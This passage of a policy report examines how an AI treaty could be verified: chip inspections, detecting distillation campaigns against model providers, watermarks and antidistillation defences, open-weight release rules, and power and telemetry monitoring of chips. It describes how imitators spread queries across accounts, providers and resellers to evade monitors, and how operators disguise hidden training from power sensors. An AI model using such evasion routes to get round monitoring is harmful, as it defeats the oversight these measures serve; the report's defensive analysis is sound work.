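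The cases above do not show that inspections work, because none of the three states faced them at the plants that made its bomb material. The IAEA did not exist until 1957, Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state. Shortages of material and industrial skill slowed the Soviet Union and Pakistan even without inspections. If running a stolen model involves no comparable shortage, an AI treaty has to create the entire obstacle.

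*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that, with some preparation, the main problems in applying nuclear verification methods to AI (secrecy, cost and legal barriers) would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control has managed. But it considers only rules on training with large numbers of specialised chips, so its conclusion does not extend to a stolen model running on a few servers.

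### Inspections when a thief needs few chips

Counting material works best when a cheat would need to take more than inspectors could miss. Nuclear inspectors already struggle to measure material that precisely at large plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Inspectors can make up for this with cameras and constant monitoring because there are very few such plants.

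The same test has very different results for different uses of a stolen model. The table is based on the earlier rough estimates of the chips each task needs and an assumed Chinese stock of 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The last column shows the share of that stock inspectors would have to find to leave too few chips for the task.

| Task | H100-equivalents needed | Share inspectors must find |
|---|---|---|
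| Answering a narrow question about a weapon | 16 to 40 or more | More than 99.99% |
| Cyber operations against many targets | 160 to 1,500 | 99.9% to 99.99% |
| Automating AI research | 10,000 to 90,000 | 95% to 99.4% |
| Serving one profession worldwide | 130,000 or more | 93% or less |

If inspectors found 98.5% of China's chips, the overall share that the AI Futures Project expects them to find, about 27,000 H100-equivalents would stay hidden. Those chips would be more than enough to answer weapons questions and run cyber operations. They would also be enough to automate AI research with a smaller model, though not with the largest, but far too few to serve a whole profession.

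Even with a perfect count of chips, a state could still run the stolen model on exempt clusters, or on declared chips unless inspectors also monitored inference.

Nuclear inspectors also have more time to detect a violation. They aim to notice missing material before a state can turn it into a weapon, and a new reactor or enrichment plant can take years to build. A state could load a stolen model onto existing chips in days and get an answer to a weapons question before inspectors noticed anything. Using the model to automate research would take much longer, so inspectors who found the site after a few months could still prevent most of the gain.

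Older controls would still apply to some weapons developed with AI. A state that used a stolen model to design a nuclear bomb would still need plutonium or enriched uranium, which the IAEA already tracks in most countries. A cyber attack requires no such material for inspectors to track.

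## Detecting distillation by monitoring queries

An imitator has to query a model running on the rival's chips, so the company that sells access to the model, the provider, can log every query and answer. Inspectors watching those chips would see only ordinary inference. The provider can more easily notice the imitator, but it has to distinguish the imitator's queries from those of millions of honest customers.

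### What providers look for

Providers can rarely tell from a single query whether someone is trying to distill their model. In a February 2026 issue brief on distillation, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lists the common ways of extracting a model's capabilities and warns that all of them also have harmless uses. Providers therefore look for patterns across many queries and accounts.

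Most of the signs in the table come from Anthropic and the September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The last one comes from CyberInsider's summary of the advisory. The right-hand column gives examples of honest customers who might show the same sign.

| Sign of distillation | Honest customer with the same pattern |
|---|---|
| Thousands of near-identical prompts | A company that sorts complaints with one template |
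| Heavy use of a few valuable skills, such as programming | A software company |
| Many accounts sending similar traffic at the same times | A business running one script from several accounts |
| Shared payment methods or internet addresses | A university or a large office |
| A new account that reaches its usage limit on the first day | A business that has just switched providers |
| Round-the-clock use of a personal subscription | A hobbyist with an automated agent |

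The number of queries from one account is a weak sign of distillation. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might well reach in a few weeks.

Anthropic says it has built programs that recognise suspicious queries, including attempts to draw out hidden reasoning, and separate tools to find accounts that act together. It has tightened identity checks for education, security research and start-up accounts, which imitators abused most often. It also shares technical details of the campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

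The three agencies recommend similar monitoring and sharing, and they also want providers to change the answers that suspected imitators receive. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a provider could, for example, have the model reason less deeply, reach the right answer by a different route or vary its style. The provider would not tell the customer, because an imitator that knew about the change could look for a way around it. The agencies say providers should still inform safety researchers and outside evaluators.

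### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate test makes many mistakes when imitators are rare. Suppose imitators control 24,000 of a provider's accounts, the number in Anthropic's February report, and assume the provider has 10 million accounts in total. A test that catches 90% of the imitators' accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 21,600 imitator accounts and about 100,000 others.

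1. The test correctly flags 0.9 × 24,000, or 21,600 accounts.
2. It wrongly flags 0.01 × 9,976,000, or 99,760 accounts.
3. The share of flagged accounts that belong to imitators is 21,600 ÷ 121,360, or about 18%.

More than four out of five flags are wrong because honest accounts outnumber dishonest ones by about 416 to one. For nine out of ten flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag only about one in 4,200 honest accounts.

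A second test would help if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. If it had the same error rates and checked only the flagged accounts, about 19,400 imitators' accounts and 1,000 honest ones would remain flagged, and 95% of the flags would be right. In practice the mistakes overlap. An honest software company that sends repetitive prompts probably also concentrates on programming, so it could easily fail both tests.

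### Judging groups of accounts

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that older detection methods assume one account carries out a whole campaign. An imitator with thousands of accounts can make each one look ordinary, but their combined queries must still serve the same goal.

Suppose the provider can sort all its accounts into groups of 20 that share some trace, such as a payment method, and that the imitators' accounts fill 1,200 of the 500,000 groups. The provider flags a group only if at least five of its accounts fail the test above. If honest accounts fail independently, an honest group has about a 1.4 in a million chance of being flagged. The provider would catch nearly all the imitators' groups and would expect to flag fewer than one honest group. Even if the test caught only 30% of the imitators' accounts, the provider would flag about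 three-quarters of their groups.

Honest accounts don't always fail independently, though. The last row of the table assumes that one honest group in 1,000 behaves just like a campaign.

| Method | Imitators' accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single accounts | 21,600 | 99,760 | 18% |
| Groups, with independent mistakes | Nearly 24,000 | About 14 | More than 99.9% |
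| Groups, with some honest groups acting alike | Nearly 24,000 | About 10,000 | 71% |

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied the harder case in which payment and network traces give no help and the provider has only the queries. The data came from a public log of real conversations with a chatbot. Khilar treated each internet address as an account and planted campaigns of 50 accounts, none busier than an ordinary user. The monitor works in four steps:

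1. It turns each query into numbers that represent its topic, and combines them into a profile of the account.
2. It compares each profile with the previous four weeks of traffic.
3. It finds the group of accounts whose profiles have moved most strongly in the same direction.
4. It raises an alarm if that group stands out more than the most unusual groups of past weeks.

Khilar held back 17 weeks of data for a final test, in which the monitor caught simple campaigns 86% to 100% of the time and raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks. In earlier tests, methods that judged accounts one by one caught almost nothing. When an early version of the monitor raised an alarm, at least 94% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. An alarm therefore gives investigators a lead to follow up with other evidence. When Khilar gave the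 method 30% of a campaign's accounts at the start, which a provider might get from payment records, it found nearly all the others, although this test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size.

The planted accounts made up between 14% and 50% of each week's accounts. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no method that caught campaigns reliably without too many false alarms. In the example above, imitators control only 0.24% of accounts, so a provider would first have to narrow the search, perhaps to heavy users or to accounts with a suspicious payment history.

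Some campaigns are nearly impossible to separate from honest use. If an honest group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a given share of weeks, then:

highest possible detection rate = false-alarm rate ÷ share of weeks with such a group

If such a group appears one week in ten and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, no test based on queries can catch the campaign more than 10% of the time. One example is honest users running a standard maths test from several accounts, who set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks in Khilar's simulation, as often as distillation did.

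A campaign that differs only slightly from honest use takes longer to find. Under simplified assumptions, the best possible test needs on average about this long:

weeks = ln(1 ÷ false-alarm rate) ÷ D

D measures how different a week's traffic looks when the campaign is running. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the provider must watch for 46 weeks if D is 0.1, and for 460 weeks, or almost nine years, if D is 0.01. During a five-year pause, an imitator that could go slowly might therefore finish before the provider was sure. But in Khilar's experiments, the campaigns that escaped every detector improved a small student model at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did.

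### Defences built into the answers

Providers can also make their answers less useful as training data. Most already hide or summarise their models' reasoning, which slows imitators but doesn't stop them. *The Distillation Game* points out that corrections, feedback and records of tool use are valuable training data too. A provider can't hide all of these from a customer who is paying an agent to do visible work.

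Another method changes the text itself. Antidistillation sampling, which researchers proposed in 2025, alters how the teacher model picks each token:

chance of a token is proportional to exp(log(p) ÷ T + λ × Δ)

Here p is the token's normal probability and T is the temperature. Δ estimates how much training on that token would harm a student model's performance. The provider calculates it with a small stand-in model because it doesn't know the details of the real student. λ sets how strongly Δ affects the teacher's choice of tokens. If two tokens have the same p but λ × Δ is 1 higher for one of them, the teacher picks that one about 2.7 times as often.

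The method harms both models, the student more than the teacher. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) found that when the teacher's accuracy fell by about 20%, the student's fell by about 40%, leaving it less accurate than before distillation. Few customers would pay for a model that had lost a fifth of its accuracy. At gentler settings, the final answers can stay correct while the reasoning deteriorates. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows examples of reasoning that contains meaningless fragments and mixes languages.

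Several newer methods try to keep the reasoning readable:

- Hartman (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, removes sentences that strongly influence the answer but repeat information found elsewhere in the text. This made distillation less effective for four student models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the teachers' own performance did not fall.
- *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) leaves the model's own reasoning alone and rewrites the version that the customer sees, in a more complicated form that is harder to learn from.
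- *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of the reasoning only for queries that the provider has flagged as malicious. Honest customers see no difference unless the provider flags them by mistake.

Hartman's models were far smaller than frontier models, so the results may not carry over. Most of these methods also protect reasoning that customers can read in full, but the leading providers already hide their models' reasoning. Hartman points out that an imitator can easily detect clumsy changes statistically, then discard the affected answers or ask again.

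### Marking answers to recognise a student later

A watermark can help a provider recognise a student model after distillation, though it doesn't prevent the distillation. When several next words would do equally well, the provider's model picks one using a secret key instead of an ordinary random number. Readers don't notice the resulting pattern, but anyone with the key can check a long text for it. A student trained on enough of this text picks up a faint version of the same pattern.

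In one common scheme, the key puts some of the possible tokens on a "green" list, and the teacher chooses green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. If half of all tokens are green, a student that never trained on the marked text should choose them about half the time. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) tests a suspected student with a standard statistical limit, Hoeffding's inequality:

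chance of a coincidence ≤ exp(−2 × n × d²)

n is the number of tokens tested, and d is how far the green share exceeds the expected one. If a student chose green tokens 53% of the time over 10,000 tokens, the chance of a coincidence would be at most exp(−18), or about one in 65 million. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites experiments in which the chance was below 10^−30.

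A student model learns just as much from watermarked text as from unmarked text. In *TextSeal* (2026), a student with 3 billion parameters learned from a 14-billion-parameter teacher's solutions to 5,000 maths problems. Its score on school-level problems rose by roughly 10 to 15 points, whether or not the solutions were watermarked. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) extends watermarking to imitators that use the teacher only as a grader. The watermark passed to the student through the scores alone. It survived further training, but was weakened by a deliberate attempt to remove it.

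In August 2026, Anthropic announced a watermark for new Claude models. Its purpose was not to catch imitators but to comply with the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. According to *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic found no loss of quality in its tests. The watermark is weaker in code and factual text, where often only one word is right, and a complete rewrite removes it. Programming is one of the skills imitators most want to copy, so the watermark would be weakest in some of their most valuable data. It also contains no information about the customer, so it could not show which account had supplied the text.

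Each of these tests requires access to the student model or at least its output, so the provider could not run them on a student that a state used only in secret.

### What honest customers pay

The Next Web objects to the agencies' advice on altered answers because an ordinary customer flagged by mistake gets worse answers and has no way of knowing. In the base-rate example, a provider that acted on single-account flags would worsen service for almost 100,000 honest customers to reach 21,600 imitators' accounts. The agencies limit the advice to cases where the provider is highly confident, which in practice means judging groups of accounts or collecting other evidence first. Even then, SecureWorld notes, publishing the advice gives any heavy user a reason to wonder whether their answers have been altered.

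Silent changes could also distort safety testing. An evaluator who sends thousands of similar questions looks much like an imitator. If the provider secretly switched the evaluator to a weaker model, the results would understate what the real model can do. Providers can avoid this by registering evaluators in advance, but an independent researcher may not want the provider to know about a test.

The other defences have drawbacks too. Hidden reasoning is harder for a customer to check, and identity checks add work for customers and exclude people who can't or won't prove who they are.

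### Limits against a state

A determined state can collect answers in several ways, only some of which a single provider can see. It can spread its queries over several companies' models, so that each company sees only part of the pattern. It can also buy access through cloud platforms and resellers, some of which remove information that identifies the customer. Resellers earn money from every query, so they have a reason to open new accounts as fast as a provider closes the old ones. Wildeford and Bearman argue in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that no company can solve this problem alone.

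An imitator can get some training data without any suspicious queries. It can buy records of other people's conversations with the model, and *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as much harder to stop than direct attacks. The queries in those records come from real users with real purposes, so monitoring their content would probably reveal nothing. Anyone can also train on the large amount of AI-written text on the public internet.

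The imitator may not need much data either. The 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for its smaller models would come to about 33 exchanges per account if spread over 24,000 accounts. Monitoring is more promising against campaigns like the one that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, with 151 million exchanges in three months, because each account has to send many queries even when thousands share the work. A monitor that limited a state to small campaigns would still be useful, since broad imitation of a frontier model takes far more data than copying one narrow skill.

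### Sharing information between rivals

Providers could see more of a distillation campaign if they shared information. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy took up this idea in a memorandum of 23 April 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the government committed to telling American AI companies about the tactics and actors involved, helping companies coordinate their defences, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

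The memorandum addresses federal departments and does not require AI companies to do anything. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, finds that the memorandum also does not discuss how imitators get the chips to use what they collect, including chips they rent abroad, or name the legal powers the government would use against the imitators.

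The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 0 to approve a bill that would create a voluntary, confidential channel between model owners and the Commerce Department. The bill would not settle whether the companies may share information with one another. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that American competition law makes them cautious about doing so, because rivals that share information can look like a cartel. Companies already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, but Bloomberg reported in April that legal uncertainty kept this sharing limited.

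According to Just Security, narrow sharing for security purposes would probably be lawful. It cites a precedent from 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that competition law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Congress wrote that protection into law the following year. The same two steps could work for distillation. In September the three agencies again asked companies to share intelligence but, as SecureWorld points out, did not say who would organise the sharing or what legal protection the companies would have.

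Sharing customers' queries would raise privacy concerns, because queries can contain medical questions, legal problems and unpublished code. Companies could still do much to help each other detect distillation by instead sharing the internet addresses, payment details and prompt templates of accounts they have already linked to a campaign. But one company's false accusation could then get a customer shut out by all of them, so a sharing scheme would also need a way for customers to appeal.

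### What a treaty could require of providers

Negotiators could add a rule on distillation to the draft treaty. It could turn some of the voluntary measures into duties for any company that sells access to a model above a certain capability:

- Verify the identity of high-volume customers, and require resellers to do the same for theirs.
- Look for groups of accounts that act together, as well as for suspicious single accounts.
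- Report suspected campaigns to the treaty's technical body, and warn other providers.
- Keep enough records to detect slow campaigns.

Wildeford and Bearman propose that American companies check their customers' identities, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. These checks would be weaker against a state, because a state issues identity documents itself.

Inspectors could test a provider's monitoring by running harmless practice campaigns and counting how many the provider caught. They would have to keep testing because honest traffic changes. Khilar found that honest users' behaviour became twice as coordinated between two periods of the same log, which makes real campaigns harder to detect.

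Trust would be harder to arrange because the United States and China would both have leading roles in the draft's technical body. An American provider that reported a Chinese campaign would therefore be showing its evidence to the accused state. That evidence could reveal how the provider had found the campaign and help the next one avoid detection. If the provider withheld it, China, which rejected the September advisory, would have little reason to accept the accusation. Inspectors from a third country could examine the records on the provider's premises and report only their conclusion, but both governments would have to accept their judgement.

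Record-keeping involves a similar conflict. A slow campaign may take a year or more to detect, but a year of stored conversations from millions of people would be a tempting target for the intelligence services the treaty is meant to restrain. A provider could delete the text after a short time and keep only numerical profiles like those in Khilar's monitor. The profiles would still reveal what each customer asked about, though in much less detail.

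## Rules for releasing model weights openly

A state that can download a strong model has no need to steal one. When a developer publishes a model's weights, every state can run the model, train it further or use it as a teacher. An open-weight model is also a better teacher than a closed one, because it gives the imitator the probability of every possible next token and runs on the imitator's own chips, where no provider can monitor the queries.

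Publication therefore reduces the incentive for theft, but only by giving the capability to everyone, including states outside the treaty.

Nobody can take published weights back, and Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If a developer shared the weights with only a small group, authorities might stop them from spreading further, but verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely hard.

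A developer can easily withdraw a hosted model, which runs only on chips the developer controls. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

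### Models released before a treaty

The draft treaty limits further training of the 50 to 100 models that were already above its cap in mid-2025, but not their use, which Scher and colleagues considered safe enough at the time.

Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released in July 2025, scores 146 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April 2026, slightly above GPT-5, and SCSP gives Kimi K3 a score of 158, level with GPT-5.5. The 12-point rise in a year is about one and a half times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A treaty that took effect at the end of 2026 would therefore leave everyone free to use models that are only a few months behind the frontier and would not become outdated during a pause.

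Allowing people to use openly released models is still the only workable rule, because governments can't find every copy. But each year without release rules raises the level of capability that a treaty has to accept, which is a reason to agree on those rules before agreeing on a pause.

The draft also sets the post-training limit per run without saying whether successive runs on the same model add up. One developer could train an open model further with just under 10^22 FLOP, which requires no report, and publish the result for the next developer to continue. Ten such runs would total nearly 10^23 FLOP, the post-training limit, and 100 would total nearly 10^24. To close this gap, a treaty would have to count all the further training in a model's history.

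The other gap is that companies could publish the weights of closed models they trained before the treaty. Publishing weights involves no training, so the compute cap does not apply. A state could object under the draft's general ban on activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence, but the draft does not mention publication. A company could also publish its best model just before the treaty took effect, perhaps because it expected the treaty to make the model less profitable.

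### Four possible rules

A treaty could restrict new releases in several ways.

| Rule | What it measures | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release above a FLOP line | Computing power used in training | Inspectors, from the developer's records | Misses efficient and distilled models |
| No release above a capability level | Results on tests of dangerous skills | The technical body or national testing institutes | Tests can miss abilities, and users can add new ones |
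| Delayed release | Time since the developer finished the model | The treaty, which sets the period | The model may still be near the frontier when the period ends |
| Release only of models that are hard to modify | Effort needed to remove safeguards or add dangerous skills | Testers who try to do both | A safeguard may fail against methods the testers did not try |

### Why a FLOP line misses distilled models

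A FLOP threshold is the easiest of these rules to apply, because the developer knows the model's training compute before release and inspectors at declared sites would already be checking it. But training compute is a poor guide to capability, as estimates from Epoch AI show, though the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
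| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 126 |
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 147 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 141 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 148 |

A training-compute limit of 10^25 FLOP for open release would have blocked the release of GPT-4's weights but allowed the release of Kimi K2.5's, even though Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher. Kimi K2.5 scores about the same as Grok 4, although its training used roughly a ninetieth of the compute.

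Distillation makes the problem worse because the student's compute total leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a treaty bans the release of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a developer wants to publish a student with 32 billion active parameters. The teacher has 100 billion active parameters and took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

1. Pre-training the student on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP.
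2. Generating 100 billion tokens of answers takes the teacher about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.
3. Training the student on those answers takes another 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP.
4. The total is still about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 29% of the line.

Including the teacher's training would raise the total to about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly seven times the line. But a rule that counted it would be hard to apply fairly, because almost any new model learns something from older ones through AI-written text on the internet. Inspectors would have to decide how much of each teacher's compute to count.

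Lowering the compute threshold would not solve the problem either. Pre-training a 7-billion-parameter student on the same 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below even the draft treaty's cap. DeepSeek's student of that size came close to R1 only on the easier maths problems, so a small student is dangerous mainly if the narrow skill it learns is dangerous. A threshold low enough to block that student's release would also block many harmless models.

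### Testing models before release

A rule based on capabilities would measure the danger more directly. Testers could check how well a model finds software flaws, helps with weapons or automates AI research, and block its release if it scored too high. The same tests would apply to distilled models.

The tests are not yet reliable. Barnett warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities, and that it is hard to turn a score into a level of risk. Once a model's weights are public, users can also remove its safeguards, train it on new material and connect it to better tools, so testers would have to do the same before measuring its abilities. Even then, someone might find better methods a year later than the ones the testers used.

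Mistakes also add up, because a regulator can't undo a release. If the tests miss 5% of dangerous models and developers submit 20 such models during a pause, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, assuming the misses are independent.

Choosing who decides would also be difficult. If the draft treaty's technical body ran the tests, the United States and China could each veto its decisions, and each might suspect the other of blocking a competitor's model. National institutes would be quicker but might be lenient with companies from their own countries.

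A treaty could also define capability by rank, for example by restricting the ten best models in the world. A ranking needs no agreement on what counts as dangerous, but a model would drop out of the top ten as soon as enough better ones appeared, without becoming any safer.

### Delays and safeguards that resist modification

A delay works best while the best models are still improving. If developers had to wait a year before publishing a model's weights, defenders could use the closed version to find and fix software flaws before attackers got the open one. By then, the best closed models would be well ahead of the released model.

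Delaying the open release of a model's weights achieves much less during a pause than when frontier models keep improving, because a model published one year into a five-year pause would still be close to the frontier for the other four. A delay also does little to limit the spread of weapons knowledge, which goes out of date slowly. Customers who query the closed version during the delay can distil it.

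The last option is to publish only models that are hard to adapt for harmful uses. A developer might leave dangerous material out of the training data, or train in safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often easily remove the safeguards of current open-weight models. Under the draft treaty, a safeguard would have to withstand at least 10^22 FLOP of unreported further training, far more than an attacker would need to teach a model a single subject.

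Leaving material out of the training data is also easier for some dangers than for others. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses without making the model much worse at ordinary work, but the skills needed to attack software are largely the same as those needed to write and repair it. A user could also supply missing facts in the prompt, without training the model further.

The most workable rule would probably combine several of these. It could require testing for any model whose training exceeded a FLOP threshold or used a large number of a restricted model's answers. Testers would try to modify the model as an attacker would, and the developer would have to wait for the results before releasing the weights. The rule would still depend on developers being honest about their training data.

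### The case for openness

Open weights let outside researchers study how a model works, repeat a developer's experiments and test its safety claims without asking permission. Companies could instead give selected researchers access on company premises, but they might exclude their critics. A treaty body could choose the researchers, although far fewer people would probably get access than under open release.

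Openness would also help to enforce a rule against distillation, because a provider could check any open-weight student for its watermark.

Another benefit of open weights is competition. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic face cheaper competition from Chinese models that customers can adapt and run themselves. If a treaty allowed only closed models near the frontier, the few companies that had trained them before the pause would be protected from new competitors for years. Governments could limit their prices or require them to serve all lawful customers, but each country would need a regulator to do so.

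Open weights also make users less dependent on a few suppliers. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) describes start-ups and research institutions around the world that use Chinese open models as an alternative to Silicon Valley. A hosted model can disappear suddenly, as Anthropic's customers learned in June. Users of open models still rely on the developer for new versions, but their downloaded copies keep working. Nobody can switch those copies off, which is also why a treaty's drafters worry about open weights.

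Hedlin argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, since most capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Safer models would help ordinary users who chose them but would do little to stop someone who wants to cause harm, because that person could download a less safe model instead.

Much of the research value and independence that open models provide comes from models well below the frontier, so a rule that restricted only the strongest models would keep many of these benefits while addressing the greatest danger. Competition would suffer more, because weaker open models put less pressure on the leading companies' prices.

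### Policy in the United States, China and the European Union

The United States does not stop companies from publishing weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models. The Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025.

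The Trump administration's August 2026 testing plan also exempts open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua reported that the voluntary tests cover only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, but that the government may review open models later if their abilities increase sharply. The White House has also left open-weight AI off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026).

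The exemption for open models gives the least scrutiny to the releases that are hardest to reverse. It makes some sense while open models are weaker than closed ones, but they are now only a few months behind.

China encourages open release but has begun to build a system that could restrict it. In July 2026 officials met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on overseas access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Later that month President Xi Jinping called for open source, but Webster notes that he also called for "security and controllability". Webster concludes that China had not yet decided how to balance the two.

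On 16 October the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The proposal was open for comment until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering at once. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) gives the thresholds for large models, which come from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster:

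- more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute
- more than 2 trillion parameters
- capability among the world's top ten

Models trained on what China classes as "core data" could not leave the country. The ministry plans to remove technologies from the list as they become outdated, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

For now, the rules are lenient towards open release. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that publishing restricted AI technology as open source would qualify for an automatic licence, and that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is above the size threshold, but its weights are already public. A successor of the same size would need a licence. DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies to complete the registration. The ministry also says that answering foreign customers' queries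 is not a technology export, so the rules would not restrict distillation of Chinese models.

The European Union's AI Act regulates the strongest open models without banning their release. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure, even if the weights are open. Developers of open-source models below this threshold are exempt from some documentation duties.

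The Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but as the example above shows, that adds very little to a student model's total. The Act's compute threshold also misses models that are strong without distillation. Epoch AI estimates that seven leading open-weight models released between July 2025 and January 2026, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is above the draft treaty's cap but below the European threshold. The European Commission can still classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities justify it.

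## Extending verification from training to inference

Rules on training and release do not stop a state from running a model it has already stolen. To find a stolen model, inspectors would also have to check what declared chips do when they are not training. They would need to answer three questions, each with a different method.

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Is the chip training a model or running one? | Measure power use, network traffic and memory |
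| Which model is it running? | Re-run a random sample of the declared work and compare the results |
| What does the operator use the model for? | Allow only models on an approved list, with stated uses |

### Telling training from inference

During training, a chip's power use drops briefly each time it updates the weights, because the update takes little arithmetic. Inference has no such step. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. Their program used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. The program caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra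 check for the power drop. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Chips have built-in counters for power, memory use and data transfers, which are easier to read. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used them to identify training with 98.2% accuracy on nine types of Nvidia chip, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases of disguised work. The counters must also be tamper-proof, because the operator's own software reads them and a cheating operator could replay old readings from permitted work.

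Both programs learned from examples of training, so a new disguise might fool them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the declared work and used a monitor to flag anything that looked different. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

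That test used one chip and a very small model. If each chip in a 10,000-chip data centre raised false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would get about 27,000 a day, so they would have to look for alarms raised by many chips at once. The recordings must also contain only the declared work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording, the monitor may classify training as normal and miss it later without any sign of a fault.

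A single power meter for the whole building would be simpler. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange corrections about once a second, so the site's power rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated such a site. Five minutes of readings revealed at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small training tests, the disguise raised the compute needed by 93% to 267%. Nobody has repeated the result at a real data centre, where other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

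Power readings are weaker evidence of how much a chip computes. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that a cheat could hide a large amount of work if inspectors relied on a power meter alone. If inspectors also re-ran the declared work under strict conditions, the cheat could hide only about 6% of capacity.

Memory use can also help inspectors distinguish training from inference, because training needs far more memory. Scher and Thiergart suggest attaching a secure processor to each chip to save snapshots of its memory, which inspectors could compare with the declared work. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a timing test that shows whether data is in the chip's own memory, since fetching it from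 elsewhere takes longer. Slow network links between groups of chips would make large training runs impractical, so inspectors would not need to classify the work.

None of these measurements would expose a stolen model, because running it looks like any other inference. Reinforcement learning would also be hard to classify with them, because it mixes training and inference.

### Re-running a sample of the work

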